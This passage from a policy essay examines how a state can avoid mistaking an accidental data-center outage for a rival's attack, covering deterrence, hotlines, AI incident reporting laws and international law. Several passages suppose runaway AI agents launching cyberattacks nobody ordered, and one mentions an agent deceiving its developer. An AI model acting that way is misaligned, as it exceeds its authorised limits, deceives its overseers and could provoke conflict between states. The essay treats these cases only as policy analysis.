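These results concern the defender's general reputation and assume that attackers know how good its detection is. They don't justify haste after a particular outage. Baliga and colleagues point out that if the attackers' behavior is held fixed, extra information can only make retaliation more accurate. That condition holds for an attack that has already happened, because nothing the defender does can change it.

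Cutting false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database to the FBI. The intruders turned out to be hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate an attack. If such mistakes became rarer, the United States could respond more confidently to the remaining alarms, and Russia would have more reason to fear retaliation. A host that learns to recognize its own accidents quickly therefore protects innocent rivals and deters guilty ones. Conversely, if rogue AI agents produce many more intrusions that no government ordered, hosts should have reason to doubt every alarm, and states that want to attack should face less risk.

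Some American senators and analysts have called for a clearer and harsher policy of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender benefits from committing in advance to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to after some signs of an attack, but may do best to commit to retaliating less after ambiguous ones. When threats deter real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

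The game ends once the defender has retaliated. A wrongly punished state can't strike back, so the model includes the danger of war only as part of a fixed penalty for a mistake. One of the more striking results is that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence. Such a weapon may well deter attackers, but the model doesn't cover what happens after the defender uses it on the wrong country. It also wouldn't prevent accidental outages, such as those caused by a technician who doesn't know that an update is faulty.

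Solar Sunrise is their main example of misidentification. They report that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, a bolder step than the defensive measures described in the Pentagon's accounts.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

Most of these dangers remain hypothetical. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that, by 2020, no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. The nearest exception that Baliga and colleagues mention is Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that it said housed hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies of past incidents, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. A Cato Institute paper using data from 2000 to 2016 finds few aggressive attacks and concludes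 that attacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks.

Researchers have several explanations for this restraint. Joshua Rovner thinks states treat hacking as a contest between intelligence services, with milder rules than war. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan emphasize practical limits: an attack may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, its effects are uncertain, and using it reveals a weakness that the other side can repair. Hacking can also replace violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed an attack on Iranian computers, and Iran did not respond violently.

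Ordinary people also seem to see cyberattacks differently from other attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about attacks that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a *firebreak*, after the cleared land that stops a forest fire. Healey and Jervis describe the finding as strong evidence that people don't judge an attack only by the damage it does.

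The firebreak may be weaker after an unexplained outage, though. Respondents knew that the weapon was software, but a minister may not yet know whether hackers, a bomb or a faulty battery took a data center offline, and until then can't tell whether the firebreak applies.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a crisis wargame with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. It tested whether players who were unsure their nuclear systems would work would strike first or become cautious, and whether certainty would make players aggressive. Fear of a cyber vulnerability did not push players toward immediate nuclear use. Players who were confident in their own cyber weapons posed the greater danger because they attacked the enemy's forces more boldly.

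This agrees with the surveys in which doubt about the culprit reduced support for retaliation. The wargames concerned confidence in weapons, not in the identity of an attacker, but they suggest that a host may be more dangerous when it is wrongly sure than when it knows it is guessing. If so, an early briefing that presents a 70 percent suspicion as fact would do more harm than a slow investigation.

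### Outages unlike those in the record

Healey and Jervis accept the record of restraint but doubt that it will hold in a severe crisis. They describe four mechanisms. In fairly peaceful times, hacking works as a *pressure release* because it lets leaders act without killing anyone. A cyber conflict over increasingly vital systems can become the *spark* of a wider crisis. Frequent crises may tempt states to *pull out the big guns* with bolder cyberattacks that their targets will be less willing to tolerate. The *escalation inversion* happens in an acute crisis. Because cyberattacks work best as a surprise, each side has a reason to launch them early if it thinks war is coming anyway.

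This last mechanism makes an accidental outage much more dangerous. Analysts who believe that a war would begin with surprise cyberattacks will take a sudden failure for the first of these attacks and expect the rest within hours. That belief raises B, just as the fear of a second attack did in the first calculation. It also removes the time engineers might have used to find the faulty update.

Healey and Jervis base part of their case on the growth of cyber forces and attacks. The American force for fighting in cyberspace grew from nobody in 1988 to about 25 people in 1998 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while attacks became more serious. The figures show that states take this kind of conflict more seriously than they used to, but a larger force doesn't necessarily lead to more wars, and states remained restrained throughout the period.

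Their explanation of the restraint is more useful for judging outages. States find cyberattacks less threatening than bombs, they write, because the attacks don't cause casualties and are temporary and covert. The failure of several critical data centers could break all three conditions. Patients may die while hospitals work from paper. Some data may be lost permanently, as happened to AWS customers in the Gulf after the Iranian strikes. And a government can't hide the failure of a national payment system the way it can keep quiet about spies reading its email.

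No known cyberattack has killed people on a large scale, so there is no precedent for how a government would react to one that did. Experiments by Shandler and colleagues suggest that deaths would weaken the public's restraint. The evidence for restraint therefore doesn't cover a mass outage that killed dozens of patients, even if a cooling failure had caused it.

War is a partial exception too. An essay published by the Atlantic Council in 2022 notes that nobody had experience of cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and advises policymakers not to rely on such operations to defuse one. The attack on Viasat that year gives limited reassurance. European countries outside Ukraine where modems failed did not respond with force, but they were not fighting, and the outage was a side effect that did little harm to most of them. A state already exchanging fire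 with the rival would have fewer reasons to wait.

The record may also leave out accidents mistaken for attacks, along with the responses to them. Researchers who collect cyber incidents normally start with attacks and record how the victims responded, so a burned-out pump that officials mistake for sabotage may never enter the data. The finding that real attacks seldom lead to war is encouraging, but it doesn't cover accidents that look like attacks.

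### When delay cools a crisis

Delay has helped some victims avoid a confrontation. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people, according to Baliga and colleagues. Foreign researchers eventually found the worm. If Iran had identified the attack in its first week, its leaders would have had to decide immediately whether to retaliate. By the time they knew, the damage was old, though Iran later attacked American banks, possibly in part as retaliation.

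Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy and deniability can create "breathing room" in which "cooler heads" prevail. She makes a narrow exception for operations that threaten military systems dependent on digital networks, especially the command of nuclear weapons. Secrecy helps because a government that hasn't announced that it was attacked doesn't have to announce a response. The anger that makes people too sure of a culprit may also fade, although the experiments on anger questioned people only once, so they did not test this.

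After a large outage, the host has less of this breathing room, since the public knows about the failure immediately. How much remains depends largely on whether services come back. If card payments work again by evening and no further site fails, n stops growing, the fear of a second attack weakens, and the threshold moves back toward its original level. The investigators can then take weeks without doing much harm. If hospitals are still offline on the fifth day and another region has just failed, each hour without a finding makes retaliation more tempting, even if the second failure happened only because exhausted engineers restarted the wrong machines.

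How long an alert lasts also depends on the rival, because generals are reluctant to stand down before the other side does. An alert that the host ordered on the first night may therefore still be in force after engineers have restored the service, and the two armies may keep watching each other while investigators look for the cause of the outage.

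## Denials, notices and outside proof of innocence

While the host's investigators work, the rival's foreign ministry will almost certainly deny that its government caused the outage. The denial may be true, but a guilty government would deny it too.

In January 2020, Iranian air defenses shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran blamed a technical fault and denied reports of a missile, but admitted three days later that its forces had fired by mistake. A government may deny even an accident, so few are likely to admit to an act they ordered.

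### Why a denial changes so little

A denial is weak evidence of innocence if guilty states nearly always deny responsibility too. In the earlier invented example of three failed operators, the rival caused 80 of the 260 outages that fit the pattern, or 31 percent. Suppose a guilty state denies responsibility 95 percent of the time and an innocent one always does. The rival then denies 76 of the outages it caused and all of the other 180. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is guilty after a denial is 76 out of 256, or about 30 percent.

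An offer to open its logs would help the rival much more. If a guilty state would make that offer 10 percent of the time and an innocent one 60 percent, the offer would come in 8 of the guilty cases and 108 of the innocent ones. The probability of guilt would then fall to 8 out of 116, or about 7 percent. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) between *signals*, which a liar can send as easily as an honest state, and *indices*, which are hard to fake.

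The same figures make a refusal damaging. The crisis column starts at 70 percent, the figure analysts reached when the two states were already close to conflict.

| What the rival does | Probability of guilt, quiet year | Probability of guilt, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 31% | 70% |
| Denies responsibility | 30% | 69% |
| Offers to open its logs | 7% | 28% |
| Refuses to open them | 50% | 84% |

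In the crisis, the offer would put the probability that the rival was responsible well below 57 percent, the threshold at which a host that feared a second attack would retaliate. The refusal would put it above 80 percent, the threshold for a calmer host.

But the crisis column probably makes refusal look worse than it is. A refusal is strong evidence of guilt only if innocent states seldom refuse, and the column assumes that 60 percent of them would still open their logs when war seemed possible. Few generals would want a hostile neighbor reading their records at such a time. If only 20 percent of innocent states would open their logs, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 70 percent to 72 percent.

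### Why an innocent state may keep its logs closed

Suppose the rival's spies broke into two of the three failed operators a year ago, to read email or to keep a way in for a future war, but had nothing to do with the outage. Releasing their logs might clear them, but it would also reveal to the host how they got in, and many ministers would find it hard to believe that intruders with that much access were innocent. The records might also reveal other victims, including some in countries that didn't know they had been hacked. A government might prefer to be wrongly suspected of one outage than to lose access that took its spies ten years to build.

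Iraq made a comparable choice before the American invasion of 2003. It had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, but for years it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He let the inspectors return in November 2002, but this did not persuade the American government.

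Some offers to help investigate are weak evidence of innocence. After the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, North Korea proposed a joint investigation and threatened serious consequences if the United States refused. The proposal gave the United States no access to North Korean networks, and North Korea could expect the refusal it got. An offer should get the 7 percent only if a guilty state would find it risky to make.

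A rival state's logs are limited evidence of its innocence. Even genuine logs record only what particular machines did, and the rival's spies may have used rented computers in another country. The rival could also edit the logs before handing them over.

To get around these problems, an innocent state could release only the outgoing traffic of the suspected machines during the hours around the outage, or let experts from a neutral country read everything and report only on that traffic. It could also tell the host where to look in the host's own records, so that the host wouldn't have to trust it. OpenAI and Hugging Face used much the same method to establish who had attacked Hugging Face, because both companies had records of the same stolen credentials.

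### Getting the message to the right desk

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's defenses before a larger strike. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. After several minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

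Norway had told Moscow about the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing. The Russians could follow the rocket's path on their own radar, which reassured them. A host state whose data centers have failed may have no comparable evidence to check, so it would depend more on a notice reaching the right people. A rival's call to the host's foreign ministry is of little use if the officers ordering an alert don't hear about it in time.

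A message works best when its recipient can check it. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Officials in Washington did not know at first who was responsible, and some suspected the Soviet Union. American carriers sent aircraft toward the ship, and Moscow could have mistaken this for the start of an intervention. Israel admitted its mistake a little over two hours after the attack began. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and the Soviet navy was near enough to check.

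In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three ways for their governments to communicate about computer incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious programs. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already passed notices about missile launches, would carry formal questions about incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

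On the first day of an outage, the centers would probably be the most useful of these channels, since officers staff them around the clock. The centers could deliver a question within minutes, but nothing obliged the other side to answer truthfully. The Obama administration used the centers' link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the election, and Russia continued to deny interfering. The telephone line depended on two officials, and the White House abolished the American official's job in 2018. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had closed the two countries' cybersecurity channel.

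Most pairs of hostile states have never had such links, but they can use a directory of contact points that the United Nations opened in May 2024. More than 100 states have since named diplomats or technical staff whom others can contact about a serious computer incident, and the UN regularly checks that these contacts respond. A host can reach someone in the rival's government on the first day and ask them to disconnect a suspicious server or preserve its records. However, participation is voluntary, and the person who answers may know nothing about what the country's spies are doing.

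### The American–Chinese channel

On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in similar words but used the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

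Beijing had been much less interested two years earlier. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic produced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments.

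On September 20 in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that the discussions had covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, which are two of the causes a host is most likely to mistake for its rival's actions.

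The United States and China have so far only promised the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not give a starting date, define which incidents would justify using the channel, or specify what information the two sides would share. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as proposed. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen a week later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, they did agree that AI should never take major military action by itself.

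Agreements like this can stall. In 2000, partly because of the Norwegian rocket, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a center where their officers would share warnings of missile launches, but the center never opened.

In his latest description of the channel, in November, Bessent said it would let each country promptly notify the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). That would help when the country with the runaway agent already knows about it. But a country in the first hour of an outage needs to ask whether anybody recognizes the failure. A useful channel would have to carry that question too, and the recipient would need some way to search its own companies' records.

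Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's automated defenses might react to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Officials might have only minutes to decide, and such a message could give them more time. But a guilty government could send any of these messages, so on its own each is about as convincing as a denial. A message is more convincing if the sender also names the machines involved and shuts the agent down, because the other government can see whether the attack stops.

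A prompt notice is also better evidence of innocence than a late one. If the rival reports a runaway agent before the host has traced anything, it gives up its chance of going undetected. If it mentions the agent only after the host has found the rival's servers, it may just be using the rogue AI excuse.

Experts expect the channel to handle only the worst cases. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

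A call to the other government also helps only if someone answers. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart on the day in February 2023 when an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon. Beijing had insisted that it was a civilian airship blown off course, while the Americans said it was a spy balloon. Some officials later thought the wind had carried it away from its planned route, so the Chinese explanation may have been partly true, but it did little to calm anyone.

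### When a company has the proof

If an AI agent caused the outage, a company may hold the evidence that would clear the rival government. The developer's records could show what task the agent had, who set it, and that no official was involved. The same records could expose the company to lawsuits and prosecution, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. The records may also be deleted before investigators can use them. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept the logs it uses to detect abuse of its programming interface for up to 30 days, and many investigations last much longer.

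Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted by VOA, says Washington and Beijing first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. Only then, he says, can the governments agree on when to notify each other, which he thinks would require technical staff. Three laws require some reporting, though parts of them are not yet in force. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

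| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | No duty to tell them |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A state office that oversees AI developers | No duty to tell them |
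| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 days after a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A national regulator, which informs the European Commission | Only under a confidentiality agreement |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", with 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure under a voluntary code | The Commission's AI Office | Only under a confidentiality agreement |

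A host in another part of the world could wait a long time for any of these reports. California allows its officials to pass them to the federal government, which could then decide whether to warn anyone abroad. If a developer took all 15 days, a warning would reach the host in the third week at the earliest. The EU law allows regulators to exchange confidential information with foreign counterparts, but only if they have an agreement in place. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

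Some outages might not have to be reported. California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that switched off three data centers without hurting anyone might fall outside that category, though the company might still have to report it if property damage exceeded $1 billion or the agent had deceived its developer in a particularly dangerous way. In the EU, a payment system that recovers by evening has been seriously disrupted, but arguably not irreversibly.

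A short deadline also does little good if the company doesn't know what its agent has done. Some of the late disclosures in 2026 came from developers who had not recognized their own agents' work. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but they are written mainly for organizations whose own networks are affected. A company whose agent has damaged someone else's network may see no sign of trouble.

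Governments could fix part of this by requiring developers to search their records when an official from another country sends them the addresses, times and stolen credentials from an attack. The developer would have to say within a day whether these matched its agents' activity. A hostile government could abuse such requests to find out what a developer's customers were doing, so the developer's own government would probably insist on screening each one.

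### An outside investigator

An independent body could check evidence that neither government trusts the other to handle. In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an international organization that would investigate attacks by states and publish what it found. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND report published the same year by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would include technical specialists from companies and universities, along with lawyers and policy experts. Governments would have no formal representatives, to avoid accusations that the consortium favored a state. It would investigate major incidents at the victim's request and publish its findings for others to examine.

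One clear advantage of a body without state members is that governments can't close it down. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and the next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

Such a body would also have serious weaknesses. It would lack the intercepted calls and informants that often reveal who gave an order, and governments are unlikely to share these with outsiders. Its member companies may sell services to the governments involved. If forged evidence fooled it, a respected institution would be defending a false accusation. Under RAND's design the victim calls in the investigators, so a wrongly accused rival could not, and a victim already sure of the culprit might never do so.

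South Korea tried something similar after its warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors. It brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and 55 days after the sinking their joint inquiry blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied responsibility, and China and Russia did not endorse the finding. In July the Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. The inquiry did not change the minds of governments that had reasons to disagree. But South Korea did not strike back during the inquiry, and its leaders could tell an angry public that an investigation was under way.

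An outside body's verdict would come too late for the early decisions, but its most useful contribution on the first day may be that calling it in lets a minister announce something other than retaliation. In the earlier formula, this lowers n, the loss from doing nothing, and so raises the threshold for a strike. Survey evidence that Americans respond better to independent experts than to intelligence agencies suggests that voters might accept the wait.

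The body might do better if it first investigated whether there had been an attack. Aviation already has a similar system. When an airliner crashes, the country where it crashed normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can send representatives. The investigators aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and they usually produce a preliminary report within 30 days. A similar rule for data centers could let engineers from the rival state examine the power records and software changes alongside the host's engineers.

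Aviation rules for investigating crashes have limits when a government is a suspect. They put Iran in charge of investigating the airliner that its own forces had shot down, and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents in the crash, rejected Iran's final report as inadequate. Applied to an outage, the same rules would put the accusing state in charge. A rival would readily believe that state if it concluded that its own cooling system had failed, but a finding that the rival was guilty would need much stronger support from outside participants in the investigation.

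## What a state may do before it knows who is responsible

An outside inquiry takes weeks at best, but the host has to act on the first day. International law lets it protect its own systems and even take unfriendly but lawful steps against a state it suspects. The rules are much stricter for actions against another country that would ordinarily be illegal.

Most of these rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Governments and courts accept most of the articles as binding custom, although they aren't a treaty. The Commission published a commentary explaining each article.

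| Response | Example after an outage | Does it depend on another state's wrongdoing? | If the host blames an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at home | Disconnecting a data center | No | No legal consequence |
| Retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) | Expelling diplomats | No | Lawful, but bad for relations |
| Countermeasure | Disabling a government server in the rival state | Yes | The host has broken the law |
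| Necessity | Disabling a foreign server that is shutting down hospitals | No | Blame is irrelevant, though the host may owe compensation |
| Self-defense | A military strike | Yes, normally an armed attack | Lawyers disagree |

### Whose acts count as a state's

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its ministries, army and intelligence services. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they were acting in an official capacity. A government whose ministry ran an AI agent that went rogue may still be responsible for what the agent did, just as it is for soldiers who ignored their orders. But the Commission was thinking of people, and lawyers have not settled how the rule applies to software that did something nobody asked for.

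Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the acts of companies, gangs and volunteers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, because money and general influence did not amount to "effective control" of their operations. In 1999, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of overall control, though they were deciding a different kind of question.

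Neither test would usually make a government responsible for an AI agent that a company in its capital launched for the company's own purposes. State ownership of the company wouldn't be enough either. The host could still complain if that government knew about the attack and let it continue. France and Germany think states have a legal duty to act in such cases, while Britain doubts that such a specific duty exists in cyberspace.

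### Countermeasures and the wrong target

A countermeasure is a normally illegal step that a state takes to make another state stop a wrong or repair the damage. It must not involve force, must be in proportion to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong. According to the commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment does so "at its own risk" and may itself be responsible if that assessment is wrong.

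CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, a worked example from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, shows how this applies to a false flag. State A wipes computers that control State B's power grid and leaves traces pointing to State C. B's spies find information that seems to confirm this, so B accuses C and causes a countrywide blackout there. B has broken the law, because C had done nothing to justify a countermeasure and an honest mistake is no excuse. A is responsible for its attack on B but not for the blackout in C, because it didn't help or force B to retaliate, or control B's retaliation. On this analysis, tricking another state into an illegal act isn't itself illegal. A state that sets off a catalytic conflict this way would owe reparation only for its own attack, and C would have to seek compensation from B.

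The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations by an independent group of experts, says that governments considering a response must act as reasonable states would in similar circumstances. But CCDCOE's *Attribution* notes that most of the experts thought a countermeasure against the wrong state was illegal even if the government had met this standard.

Article 52 also requires the host to call on the other state to meet its obligations, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The host can skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights, for example by freezing money that the other state could quickly withdraw. These steps resemble the stopping points that Kahn wanted before a decision for war, and they give an innocent rival a chance to answer. Countries disagree about how these rules apply to cyber operations. CCDCOE lists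 Australia, France, Japan and the United States among those that accept cyber countermeasures, and Brazil, China and Cuba among those that have been cautious.

### How much evidence a government needs

No rule fixes how certain a government has to be about who is responsible before it takes countermeasures. International courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", which CCDCOE explains as showing that a claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. The state that took the countermeasure has to supply this evidence. It isn't clear whether being 70 percent sure would be enough.

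The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that the burden of proof depends on the seriousness of the alleged wrong and on the planned countermeasure. The response threshold is similar, in that a host needs to be more certain before it does something more harmful.

Britain, Germany and the United States have each said that a government has no general duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* cites October 2016, when American officials publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee without offering evidence. But if the accused state goes to court, the accuser may have to reveal its sources or lose the case.

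### Acting without naming a culprit

Article 25, on necessity, lets a state break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Unlike countermeasures and self-defense, it doesn't depend on anything the other state did first. The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested.

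Suppose commands from a server in a neutral country are shutting down a state's hospitals, and the neutral country's officials aren't responding. The state's engineers could disable the server remotely without knowing whether it belongs to a gang, a spy agency or a company that has lost control of its AI agent. Necessity may excuse the intrusion if the state can prove the danger.

The conditions are narrow. The evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the danger. The commentary tolerates some uncertainty, but a vague fear that more sites might fail is not enough. The host must use any lawful alternative, even a slower or more expensive one. If engineers could save the hospitals by blocking the server's address, they would have to do that instead. The measure also must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, as it might if the same server runs an emergency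 service in the neutral country.

A state can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, so other states might argue that a government that ignored years of warnings about its data centers can't use the plea. The Dutch government considers banking, electricity and water essential interests, and a national payment system would probably qualify too.

Necessity doesn't cover retaliation, and a state can invoke it only while the danger lasts. The Commission didn't intend it to justify uses of force that other rules already govern, so it gives states no general permission to bomb a data center. The Commission kept the conditions strict partly because governments had abused the idea, as Germany did when it pleaded necessity for invading Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. Judges have also been strict. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that necessity justified abandoning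 a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, because Hungary had other options and had helped cause the situation.

### A reasonable mistake in self-defense

The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Most outages would not count as armed attacks, even if a state caused them, but one that killed many hospital patients might. Lawyers disagree about whether a state hit by such an outage would be acting legally if it struck back at a rival that it reasonably but wrongly believed was responsible.

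On the strict view, which CCDCOE takes, a mistake about who is responsible doesn't excuse any of the responses in the Commission's Articles, including self-defense. The ICJ took a similarly strict approach to evidence in 2003. During the Iran–Iraq War, a missile had hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine had badly damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran both times and attacked Iranian oil platforms. The court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident, and called the mine evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It did not accept a sincere American belief as a substitute for proof.

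The opposing view is that a reasonable belief should be enough to justify self-defense, as it is in many countries for a person who defends himself against what looks like a gun. A government under attack may not survive long enough to collect evidence that would satisfy a court. The Tallinn Manual's reasonableness standard leaves some room for this view, since its experts' exception concerned countermeasures. The United States has also defended a mistaken use of force as self-defense. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they took for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The United States later paid the victims' families but did not accept legal liability.

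The main difficulty is deciding what an innocent rival may do if the host strikes it by mistake. If the strike is lawful, the rival may have no right to resist it. If the strike is unlawful, the rival can fight back, even though the host also thinks it is defending itself. One possible compromise is to treat the strike as illegal, so that the host owes compensation, but to blame the host less than a deliberate aggressor.

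### The first hours

The host doesn't need a legal excuse for most of what it should do on the first day, because it is acting on its own territory. According to Smith and colleagues, the players in RAND's exercise named three "no-regret" options: hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that an attacker may have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. The label is too optimistic, because any of these steps can destroy evidence or frighten the rival if done carelessly.

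Restoring hospitals and payments is urgent, and it also reduces the pressure to retaliate. Before restarting systems, engineers should save any evidence that a restart would erase and check that the backups don't contain the same faulty update or the same intruder. If a restored service fails again an hour later, ministers could take the failure for a second attack. Restoring services seldom alarms a rival, but it might if the armed forces get their systems back before hospitals do. Players in RAND's game wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, which a state has to build before a crisis.

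Isolating a suspect data center can stop an intruder from reaching other sites. It also alerts the intruder, who may have programmed the malware to delete itself when it loses contact. The Solar Sunrise investigators were able to watch their intruders quietly, but a state whose hospitals are offline can't wait as long.

The host should disconnect particular machines or buildings rather than block all traffic from the rival's territory. A general block would cut off ordinary businesses and perhaps the channels the rival could use to explain itself. The rival's generals might also think that the host was protecting itself before attacking. Players in a RAND game doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable systems and a way to work with the companies that run them.

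### The first days

Once the immediate damage is under control, the host has to protect the sites that are still working. If it suspects an attack, it will want to install security updates everywhere at once, but if a faulty update caused the outage, this could bring down the remaining sites. Engineers can test each change at one site first, but this leaves the others exposed for longer. Updates and password resets may also remove traces of an intruder waiting at a working site, so engineers should save each site's logs before changing anything.

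Hardening military command systems is more likely to alarm the rival. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, using new message formats and periods of radio silence. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert, though historians disagree about how seriously its leaders feared an attack. A host that moves its commanders onto reserve networks after an outage may look equally threatening. The host can reduce the risk of alarm by leaving missiles, ships and aircraft where they are and by telling the rival that the changes are defensive.

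Preparing plans to neutralize robots and drones is harmless, but carrying them out near a border may not be, because jamming the host's own drones could also affect the rival's aircraft. A host whose drones are behaving normally should probably keep the plan ready without carrying it out.

The police will want to preserve the servers as evidence, but a careless seizure could destroy some of it. If the servers belong to a company from the rival state, that state's government may see the seizure as the start of a campaign against its businesses. Copying the data with the company's staff present would be less provocative, provided none of them is a suspect.

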